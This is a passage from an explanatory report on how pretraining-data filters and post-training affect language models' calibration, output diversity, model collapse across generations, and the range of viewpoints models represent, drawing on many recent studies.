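Most people use post-trained models, and post-training changes a model's confidence independently of the corpus. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and Vempala reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and clearly less so after it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models were often overconfident. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B to see which kind of training was responsible. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version then trained on preferences between answers was not. Step-by-step reasoning can also disturb calibration, and it made base models underconfident on mathematics problems.

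Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that gives that answer when uncertain. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match it. At a threshold of 90%, a model would lose nine points for a wrong answer and gain one for a right answer.

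Ordinary benchmarks also do not detect any overconfidence that filtering causes. A model that is 96% sure of the majority view and one that is 90% sure will give the same answer and get the same score. Developers who choose filters by benchmark accuracy would not notice the difference.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have changed only the filter and then measured calibration. Mohri and colleagues varied the filter but measured only loss and accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues did measure calibration, but they compared finished models whose training corpora differed in many ways.

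Much of the material for such an experiment already exists. Aynetdinov and colleagues released their German base models and the filtered text used to train them. The best comparison is between the models trained on random pages and on coherent pages, because each was trained on 100 billion tokens in a single pass, although their token vocabularies differ. Models trained on the more strictly filtered sets would show a larger effect, but it would be hard to separate from the effect of repeating the training text.

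A researcher could choose questions on which German web pages disagree, including some that most pages get wrong, and count how often each answer appears in each training set. They could then sample 50 answers from each model to see whether its confidence in an answer depends on how often that answer appears in its training set, on whether it is correct, or on neither. Models this small learn few facts, which limits the choice of questions, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models with fewer than a billion parameters can be well calibrated.

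## How uniform is AI output, and is the corpus the cause?

A filter that makes some claims rarer in the training text could make a model's answers more alike. Most studies that measure variety find that AI answers vary less than comparable human text. But the corpus is only one possible cause, and the clearest evidence so far concerns post-training.

### Counting distinct claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the epistemic diversity of 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They inserted each of 155 topics, from democracy to K-pop, into the same 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay. The models produced 1.7 million answers.

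Llama 3.1 70B then split the answers into 70 million claims, three sentences at a time. The researchers grouped claims by meaning, putting two together if a smaller model judged that each implied the other. For example, "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "In 1989 the Berlin Wall came down" would form one group, but "The Berlin Wall fell" would not join them because it doesn't imply the year.

Finally, they calculated an index that ecologists use to compare the variety of species, called Hill-Shannon diversity:

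D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. The result is an effective number of claims, like the effective number of topics used to compare corpora. If a model makes four claims, one taking up 70% of its output and the other three 10% each, its diversity is about 2.6.

Samples of equal size would understate the diversity of the more varied models because they would miss more of those models' rare claims. The researchers therefore used the number of claims that appeared only once or twice to estimate how much of each model's range its sample covered, then trimmed the samples to the same coverage.

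GPT-5 was the most diverse model, averaging 2,621 effective claims per topic. The top 40 Google results for the same topics averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. The true gap is probably wider, because the search results often had lower coverage than the trimmed samples. But diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen, most of all in Gemma 3 and GPT-5.

Models also gave more varied answers when given passages from a web search along with the question. Their estimated diversity was about 1,600, compared with 940 when they answered from memory. Small models scored about 220 points above medium-sized ones, and large models about 190 points below. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more and so repeat the same claims. Small models may also make more mistakes, which would raise their scores because the index counts false claims the same as true ones.

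A topic's country made little difference to most answers from memory. Web search helped most on general topics and on those from a few countries, including the United States, India and France. The researchers had searched from the United States, and the benefit was larger for countries whose search results were more varied. For five of eight countries, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language, and the reverse was not clearly true for any of the eight. All the prompts were in English, so the same models might do better in other languages.

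### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared whole answers to 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared pairs by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

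The similarity score is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to zero when they are unrelated. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, though they come from the same developer.

For comparison, answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher, because they share a subject and a format. Using answers from the original study, they measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one calling time a river and the other calling it a thief. The table compares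 these pairs with the original results under a sampling method intended to increase variety.

| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, from the original study | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, as labelled by an AI model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, as grouped by embedding | 61% | 32% |

A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. But pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence still needs explaining. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* presents the figure for unrelated requests only as a guide to the scale.

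Counting metaphors avoids the problem with embeddings. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90% compared time to a river. But answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Neither study collected a usable set of human answers, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so their answers might be nearly as uniform.

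*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared six models with people on two tasks, writing maths problems and commenting on essays. The models' maths problems were 41% to 112% more similar to one another than the human ones, and their comments were 27% to 50% more similar. When the researchers masked superficial differences in the comments, the gap widened to between 48% and 59%. The models also exaggerated habits already common among people. For example, 48% of human comments included requests for mechanical fixes, and the models' comments included them even more often.

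Models can share ideas and still write differently. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that reviews by six models fell into separate clusters by style, with Gemini 3 Pro closest to the human reviews. A single similarity score combines style and meaning, so similarity in one can obscure differences in the other.

### Which ideas become more common

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, looked at which ideas survive post-training. They asked base and post-trained models from eight open families for the best way to address climate change, using 64 wordings of the question and collecting 50 answers to each. They then used GPT-5-mini to extract keywords from the answers and sorted these into 48 topics.

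Post-trained models mentioned renewable energy more often than base models did, and alternative economic systems and social or political change less often. For large post-trained models, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times those for base models. The paper describes this as 45 times more likely, but an odds ratio overstates the difference in likelihood when an event is common. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, odds 45 times as high would mean about 83%, or roughly eight times as often.

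The changes did not always favour the same kind of idea. Post-trained open models mentioned nuclear power less than base models did, while a group of newer models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-5 Nano, mentioned it much more. On poverty and homelessness, post-training promoted worker retraining but also universal basic income, an unconventional policy. Mentions of reforming landlords' practices became less common.

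The models were also asked for the best solution, often in a single sentence. A model that always answers "renewable energy" may have learned about land reform and economic alternatives but rank them lower. The results therefore show what a model offers by default, which matters to users who don't ask a second question, but little about what it has learned.

### Effects on human writing

People's own writing can also become more uniform when they use AI to polish it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT. They report that the variance in writing complexity across texts fell by 21% to 50%.

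The detailed results are slightly less consistent. Of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and type of text in the main table, variance fell by a statistically significant 18% to 51% in ten, and by an amount that was not significant in one. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, variance rose by 23%, which narrowly missed significance. The texts kept nearly all of their meaning, as measured by embeddings.

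In a separate collection of writing by people with known traits, polishing also made classifiers worse at identifying authors' age, gender, politics and personality. The classifiers mistook Republicans for Democrats more often than the reverse.

Outside the experiment, writing complexity became less varied on Reddit, in local news and in computer science abstracts after ChatGPT's release, although the variance in abstracts was already falling. Greater AI use predicted later falls in variance on Reddit and in abstracts, but not in local news.

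Wording can become more uniform without ideas becoming more uniform. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. The code became more alike in its literal wording, but the study found no sign that contestants' approaches did. Creative tasks may differ. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), in its review of earlier research, cites Doshi and Hauser's finding that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another.

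People's speech has changed too. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) measured how often speakers in 824,634 podcast episodes used words that ChatGPT overuses. To estimate how common these words would have been without ChatGPT, they used other words that had followed similar trends before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, use of "delve" in unscripted science and technology podcasts rose to about 44% above this estimate. It later fell to 15% below, perhaps because people had learned to associate the word with AI. Other words, such as "meticulous", stayed above their estimates.

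In an experiment with 496 people, Yakura and colleagues had a chatbot use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup", during a picture game. When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. This shows that people pick up a chatbot's vocabulary, but not that they pick up its opinions. People also copy words from one another.

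### Post-training with the corpus held constant

Comparing versions of a model that share a pretraining corpus shows how much uniformity arises after pretraining. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares versions of Olmo 3, whose developers released models from every stage of training. All the versions tested start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, trained on Dolma 3. The Think version is trained to reason before answering, the Instruct version answers directly, and RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

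The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's diversity set to 100%.

| Version | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
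| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Post-training therefore removed about two-thirds of the diversity in the two standard versions, and the filter that produced Dolma 3 cannot explain why they differ from RL-Zero. The source of the example answers seems to matter. Think's examples came from only two AI models, while Instruct's came from a wider mix. Instruct started from Think after Think's first training stage and regained some of the lost diversity.

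Not all of this loss is harmful, because a model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a coding benchmark and 83% on an instruction-following test. An AI judge also preferred the post-trained models' short stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, though AI judges have biases that may overstate the improvement.

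The stories also show that diversity of wording can rise while diversity of meaning falls. After post-training, the Think model's vocabulary diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one measure, while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Preference training could narrow answers because of what people like. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that annotators tend to favour answers that a base model considers likely, even among answers matched for correctness, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). This is known as typicality bias. A simple model shows its effect. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of giving answer y and q(y) the answer's real quality, and suppose people's ratings follow

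r(y) = q(y) + α log p(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. Preference training usually raises the reward while penalizing departures from the base model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) = p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, any positive α shifts probability toward the more common ones. If α equals β, three such answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end up at about 78%, 20% and 2%, even if nobody dislikes the third.

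*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which post-trained models asked to spread their choices evenly over several options gave the same option more than 94% of the time. But post-training does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on example answers left some models more varied than their target and others less, depending on the model and the data.

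### Preferences that base models already have

Post-training may also expose preferences that a model learned from its corpus. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five subjects they planned to test or used the comparisons they expected. The model still had a favourite comparison for four of the five subjects.

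The researchers then tried to teach the model an odd metaphor, that time is a sandwich. After training on one example, the model instead compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It needed about five to seven copies of the example to learn the odd comparison, but only one copy to learn a plausible comparison.

An assistant-style opening also made base models' answers more uniform, without any further training. Given a plain opening, the base model compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, the base version of Olmo 3 called time a thief in 85% of cases, and the base version of Qwen3 did so in 76%.

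Base models therefore contain both the variety and the cliché, and the prompt affects which one appears. The opening sounds like a chatbot, so it may lead the model to imitate chatbot answers in its training text. Filters whose reference sets include chatbot answers, such as those behind DCLM and Dolma 3, could make this imitation more likely. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the corpora in detail, but they found in a preliminary analysis that the frequency of a comparison in pretraining text did not by itself predict whether a model would favour it.

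### How much could the filter explain?

The filter could have reduced Olmo 3's diversity before post-training, but we can't tell how much from the figures from Karouzos and colleagues, because they set the base model's diversity at 100%. Peter and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, noting that base models already learn from a filtered version of human knowledge.

The trend over time is evidence against a very large effect. AI-labelled quality filters became the dominant approach from 2024, yet Wright and colleagues found that newer models made more varied claims. However, developers changed many other things in those years, and the leading ones do not publish their filters, so variety could have increased even more without the filters.

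Post-training could also amplify a modest effect of filtering. In the earlier example, a filter cuts a view's share of the pages from 10% to 4.3%. If a base model gives the view in proportion to its share, and typicality bias then squares the probabilities, as it does when α equals β, the view would appear in 1.2% of final answers without the filter and 0.2% with it. The filter would then cut the view's share of the corpus by a factor of 2.3 but its share of answers by a factor of about six. Attributing the loss to only the corpus or only post-training would miss this interaction.

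Separating the effects of filtering and post-training requires varying both. A researcher could train several base models on equal amounts of unrepeated text from one crawl, changing only the filter. One model would learn from random pages, one from pages filtered to remove broken text, and others from pages chosen by the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. The researcher would then post-train separate copies of each model in the same two or three ways. People should write the example answers for post-training, because answers written by an AI model could pass the effects of that model's own filter to every version.

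The researcher could count distinct claims before and after post-training, as Wright and colleagues did, but also check which claims are true, so that extra mistakes are not counted as diversity. If the corpus matters, differences between the base models should persist or widen after identical post-training. If post-training dominates, the models should end up about equally uniform, much as the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 did despite losing diversity at different stages.

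## Does the narrowing grow from one model generation to the next?

Text from one generation of models can become training text for the next, so the effects of filtering could build up. A model writes a new page or rewrites an old one, and the page goes onto the web or straight into a corpus. A filter scores it alongside human writing, and a new model trains on whatever passes. If each round removes some unusual text and nobody replaces it, small losses add up. How fast they add up depends on how much of the text comes from models, what the filter prefers and how much human writing enters each round.

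### How much of the web AI has written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that an AI model had written or edited. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when almost no page could have been AI-written. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The estimate leaves out pages with very little text, and it counts pages that a person wrote and then polished with AI the same as pages that a model wrote from scratch.

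AI text is unevenly spread. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was about 30% on .com sites but 6% on .gov and .edu sites. It was 12% among the sites that other sites link to most, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% among the least-linked sites, which include small businesses and hobby sites like the beekeeper's.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted whole sites instead of pages. It classified 20.9% of the English-language sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 as mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The true figure is probably higher, because the detector misses text from the newest models. The study examined only pages that had passed Dolma's rule-based quality filter, so simple rules evidently let through a lot of machine-written text.

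The share of AI-written pages in a finished corpus also depends on the quality filter. If the share is 24% before filtering and the filter keeps AI-written pages at twice the rate of human ones, the selection formula gives a share of 39% afterwards. If it keeps them at half the rate, the share is 14%. Two earlier findings point towards the higher figure. DCLM's reference set contains AI-written answers, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave pages higher scores after a language model had rewritten them.

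### Rewriting pages for training

Developers also deliberately add AI text to training data. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, 2024) introduced WRAP, in which a chatbot paraphrases web pages in a chosen style, such as that of Wikipedia or a question-and-answer list. A new model then trains on both the original pages and the paraphrases. On C4, this made pretraining about three times faster.

The scale of synthetic rephrasing has grown quickly. Nvidia rephrased two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC corpus. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes generating over eight trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text, for Trinity Large, an open model trained on 17 trillion tokens.

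*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares rewriting styles by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. Half the tokens came from pages with high FineWeb-Edu scores, and half came from rewritten versions of such pages. The table gives average scores on 12 benchmarks.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
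| High-scoring FineWeb pages, no rewriting | 11.8 |
| DCLM, no rewriting | 13.8 |
| Half rewritten as textbook-like passages | 11.8 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems | 15.3 |

Pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia gave better results than the original pages, but not better than DCLM. The largest gains came from formats that present a problem or question, as many benchmarks do. A rewriting model with one billion parameters worked about as well as one with 27 billion, so the method takes little enough compute to use on a very large corpus.

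*RePro* (2025) compared rewriting with using the same total computation for more training passes over the best 40% of the original text. Rewriting did better in all five task categories, so the gains do not come only from the extra computation.

Rewriting could preserve unconventional content that a filter would discard. If a model rewrote the beekeeper's Scots page as questions and answers, the advice might pass the filter, but the Scots would be lost. The benchmarks that Niklaus and colleagues used do not test whether a rewritten page keeps its author's dialect or opinions.

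Rewritten text is also less varied. In *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, Jiao and Xiong (2026) compared 1,000 rewritten texts with 1,000 from DCLM and found that the rewritten ones varied less in wording, information density and effect on a model. Developers sometimes rewrite the same page repeatedly, and those of the Chinese model Kimi K2 did so up to ten times.

Filters that score one page at a time can miss this repetition, because ten good paraphrases of a page will all score well even if the last nine add little. Jiao and Xiong built groups of rewritten texts with nearly the same average usefulness when measured one by one, but the groups as wholes differed widely in how much they helped a small model. On tasks where the model had to write its own answer, choosing groups by their joint effect improved the base model's scores by 16.9%, against 6.3% for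 choosing by individual usefulness. The two methods did about equally well on multiple-choice tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would miss the difference.

### Model collapse

Concern about training on AI text grew after *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) described what happens when each model learns from the output of the one before. The models first lose rare content (early model collapse), and later their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data (late model collapse).

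The main cause is that every training set is a finite sample. Suppose an idea appears in a share q of a model's output, and the next model trains on M texts drawn at random from that output. The chance that none of the texts contains the idea is

(1 − q)^M ≈ e^(−Mq)

where Mq is the number of copies to expect. If that number is one, the idea goes missing 37% of the time. If it is five, the risk is 0.7%. A view found in 10% of a million texts is in no danger. In this simplified setting a model can only repeat what it has seen, so an idea that goes missing once never comes back. Rare content therefore disappears first.

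Random sampling doesn't favour common ideas on average. An idea with a 10% share has an expected share of 10% in every later generation, but its actual share drifts up and down until only one idea is left. The 10% idea has a 10% chance of being the one that survives. Diversity falls very slowly in a large corpus. In a corpus of M texts, the chance that two randomly chosen texts contain different ideas is multiplied by 1 − 1/M each generation, so with a million texts it would take almost 700,000 generations to halve.

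Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a continuation of each passage, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this. Later models generated more text that was highly probable under the first model, along with some strange text that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly. They generated the text with a method that searches for likely continuations, so the method's bias toward predictable text probably added to the random losses.

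### Keeping the original data

In that experiment, most or all of the original text disappeared after the first round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that real corpora grow instead, with new AI text joining the older human text. They compared the two cases mathematically for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If c is the first model's error, the error of the nth model is

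- c × n, if each round's data replace the previous data
- c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), if all the data accumulate

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are, because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data and squaring the error shrinks the effect of its noise to 1/n².

Small language models behaved similarly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained them on children's stories. Prediction error rose from round to round when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows that keeping the first dataset helps but doesn't show whether human writing does.

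Rare content can disappear even when the average error is low. In a test on pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data still produced the main kinds of variation but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

Researchers have disagreed about collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from error that grows without limit to the disappearance of rare content. They consider the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic because these assume that developers throw away all their earlier data. However, they regard the loss of rare content as a real threat.

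Later results are more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This result is compatible with the bound for accumulated data, since error can stay below a limit without falling further. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that training on accumulated synthetic maths problems strengthened the skills a model was already good at and weakened the others.

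### What selection adds

Random sampling mostly endangers ideas that appear only a few times. Selection can also remove a common idea if texts that express it keep getting low scores. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the effects of repeated selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example was image generators that offer four pictures and let the user choose one, which may then enter a training set.

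In their model, the generator produces K outputs, and a person picks output x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) measures how much people like it. The next generator trains only on the picks. If K is very large, the probability of each output changes from pₜ(x) to

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r under pₜ)

Outputs with above-average rewards become more common, which raises the average. Suppose half the outputs have an e^r of 2 and half have an e^r of 1. The share with the higher value grows to 67%, then 80%, then 89%, and the average of e^r rises from 1.5 to 1.67, 1.8 and 1.89. Each increase equals the current variance of e^r divided by its current average. The average therefore rises more slowly as the outputs' rewards become more alike, and it stops rising when they are all equal.

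Ferbach and colleagues proved that this happens for any K of two or more. In the long run, only outputs with the highest reward remain. The proof assumes that each generator reproduces its training data perfectly, that people's preferences never change, and that rewards have an upper limit that some of the first generator's outputs reach.

Repeated selection eliminates variety in reward, but it can preserve other kinds of variety. Outputs that tie for the highest reward all survive in their original proportions. If a judge scored two opposing views exactly the same, the balance between them would not change.

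A score can depend on something it was not meant to measure. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues trained a generator on pictures of ten kinds of object, such as planes and animals. In each round they favoured the pictures that a classifier could label most confidently, whatever the label. The ten kinds started out about equally common but became more and more unequal, presumably because some were easier for the classifier to recognize. A text filter that favours one side's usual format could likewise widen the gap in how common different viewpoints are.

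When the researchers mixed real pictures into every round, the ten kinds stayed roughly equally common, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. They also proved a limit on how far the outputs can drift from the real data, which applies if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of each training set, where K is the number of options to choose from. With four options, that means less than a quarter. Their picture experiment stayed stable when selected outputs made up a third, but this does not guarantee stability at that share.

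Preferences may also change as people get used to what models produce. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, modelled preferences that drift towards a generative model's recent output. Without real data, an output that dominated at the start and closely matched people's preferences would take over completely, so the outcome could depend on the starting point. With enough real data in each round, the system settled into the same mixture from any starting point. AI judges might drift in a similar way, since developers train new judges on text that older judges selected.

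### When selection helps

Selection is useful when the score tracks correctness. Suppose a model gets 80% of arithmetic problems right, and a checking program passes 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Among the answers that pass, 97% are right. If a new model learns to answer at that rate and its answers go through the same check, 99.7% of those that pass are right. The answers become less varied, but only because there are fewer mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) treats such checks as a way to prevent collapse.

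A small bias in the score can matter more once the mistakes are gone. Suppose a judge rewards correct answers and adds 0.1 to the reward for familiar phrasing. When all the remaining answers are correct, phrasing is the only difference left to select on. With many candidates per choice, the odds in favour of familiar phrasing are multiplied by e^0.1 in each round, an increase of about 10%. After ten rounds, they are 2.7 times what they were at the start.

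Programs can check arithmetic and much computer code, but not most disputed claims. In 1970, for example, no program could have checked whether bacteria cause ulcers.

### A minority view over several rounds

In the earlier example, a filter that kept texts expressing a view at 0.4 times the rate of other texts cut the view's share from 10% to 4.3%. Each further round multiplies the view's odds by 0.4 again, so its share falls to 1.7% and then 0.7%.

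This assumes that all the text in each new round comes from the previous model, that the model expresses the view exactly as often as its training text did, and that the filter's preference stays the same. The table compares this case with two others in which human writers supply half the text each round, and 10% of what they write still expresses the view.

| Round | All text from the previous model | Half human text, everything filtered | Half human text, added after filtering |
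|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 6.4% |
| Long run | 0% | 2.6% | 6.3% |

The middle case is closest to how developers build web corpora, because they filter both human and AI pages. In that case, human text stops the decline but does not reverse it, because the filter also removes most of the new human pages that express the view. Adding human text after the filter protects the view much better, but it would also bring back spam.

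At the current level of AI text, repetition matters much less than the filter. If 24% of the text in each round came from models and the rest from people, and the filter applied to all of it, the first round would cut the view's share from 10% to 4.3%, and over later rounds it would settle at about 3.6%. The gap between 4.3% and the long-run level would widen if the AI share continued to grow, developers relied more on rewritten pages, or the filter kept AI pages at a higher rate than human ones.

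The calculation also assumes that people's views stay the same. If people adopt some of a model's views, as they have adopted some of its vocabulary, the view's share of human text would fall as well.

### Knowledge collapse

Knowledge collapse is the narrowing of what a whole community knows, rather than of what one AI model can produce. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), Andrew Peterson models people who can learn from the full range of knowledge at full price, or pay less to learn from an AI system that leaves out the rare parts. Unlike an AI model being trained, they can choose the expensive source if they think rare knowledge is worth the price. In the standard version of his model, a 20% discount on AI left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did. The figure depends on his assumptions, but it shows how people who each make a sensible choice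 to save money could together narrow what everyone knows.

Having several different models might slow the narrowing. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. In each of ten rounds, the models wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages. The researchers then pooled and shuffled these continuations and divided them among the models as the next training data. They judged each group by how well its models predicted real Wikipedia text.

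A single model did best at first because its training data wasn't split among several models, but it then deteriorated quickly. Averaged over the ten rounds, groups of four did best. Groups of 16 started poorly but improved over time, and with a larger model they did best overall. Replacing 10% of the AI text with original text in each round helped the single model most, but groups still did better in the long run.

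Hodel and West suggest that a model can learn something from another model's text that it cannot learn from its own. Part of the benefit may arise simply because each model in a large group trained on less AI text per round and so had less opportunity to absorb errors, though follow-up tests indicated that this was not the whole explanation. The researchers measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, not how many distinct ideas survived, so the link to knowledge collapse is indirect. The models also differed only in which random part of the same text they had trained on. Commercial models differ in more ways, which might make them better at correcting one another, except where their developers have copied the same filter.

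## What happens to the range of values a model can represent?

Filtering can also change whose values a model expresses. Many questions of value have no single correct answer, so a developer can't excuse the loss of a minority view by saying it was probably wrong. How much the loss matters depends on whether people want the model to survey opinions, argue for one, or represent the public.

### Three kinds of pluralism

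Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can represent differing values:

- **Overton pluralism**: the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism**: the model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when a user asks for it.
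- **Distributional pluralism**: the model gives each answer as often as people in some chosen population would.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked Americans whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, and found six distinct views. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, about 5% accepted some regulation but affirmed gun rights, and the remaining 34% or so held the other four views.

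If a model's answer covers only the first two of the six views, its Overton coverage is 0.33. Weighting each view by the number of people who hold it raises the score to 0.66. To pass a steerability test, the model would have to argue against new restrictions in terms that opponents of gun control recognize as their own.

For distributional pluralism, a researcher could ask the question 100 times and look for about 61 answers in favour of stricter laws, 5 mixed answers and 34 spread over the other views. The usual score is the total variation distance,

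TVD = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of people and of model answers that take view i. It equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. A model that always favours stricter laws scores 0.39, and a perfect match scores zero.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. If it lists all six views every time, it has full Overton coverage but doesn't answer as the public would. Sorensen and colleagues point out that each kind has risks. Listing every view can create false balance, steering can reduce a group to a stereotype, and matching a population means repeating its harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

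Distributional pluralism depends most directly on the corpus. If a base model voices views in proportion to their share of its text, the filter in the earlier example, which cut a view's share from 10% to 4.3%, would distort the model's answers. The model would still have plenty of text from which to learn to describe the view or argue for it. Even an unfiltered crawl would not match public opinion, though, because the people who write online are not a random sample of the public.

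### How much text does a view need?

A model can hardly express a perspective that is nearly absent from its training data, but even a tiny share of a modern corpus is a lot of text. In a corpus of six trillion tokens, 0.001% is 60 million tokens, or several hundred books. Right-leaning documents made up only 1.5% of the sample that Ceron and colleagues took from OLMo-2's pretraining corpus. At that rate, the full 22.4-terabyte corpus would contain more than 300 gigabytes of them, assuming they are of average length.

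No published experiment seems to have measured the minimum amount of text supporting a view that a model must train on to be able to argue for it. A researcher could find this minimum by training several models on the same corpus, removing a different amount of the supporting text for each, and testing which models could still argue for the view.

The closest early work is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023). They further pretrained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and Reddit posts with the same three leanings. They then scored each model's responses to the 62 statements of the political compass test, which places people on an economic scale and a social scale, each from −10 to 10.

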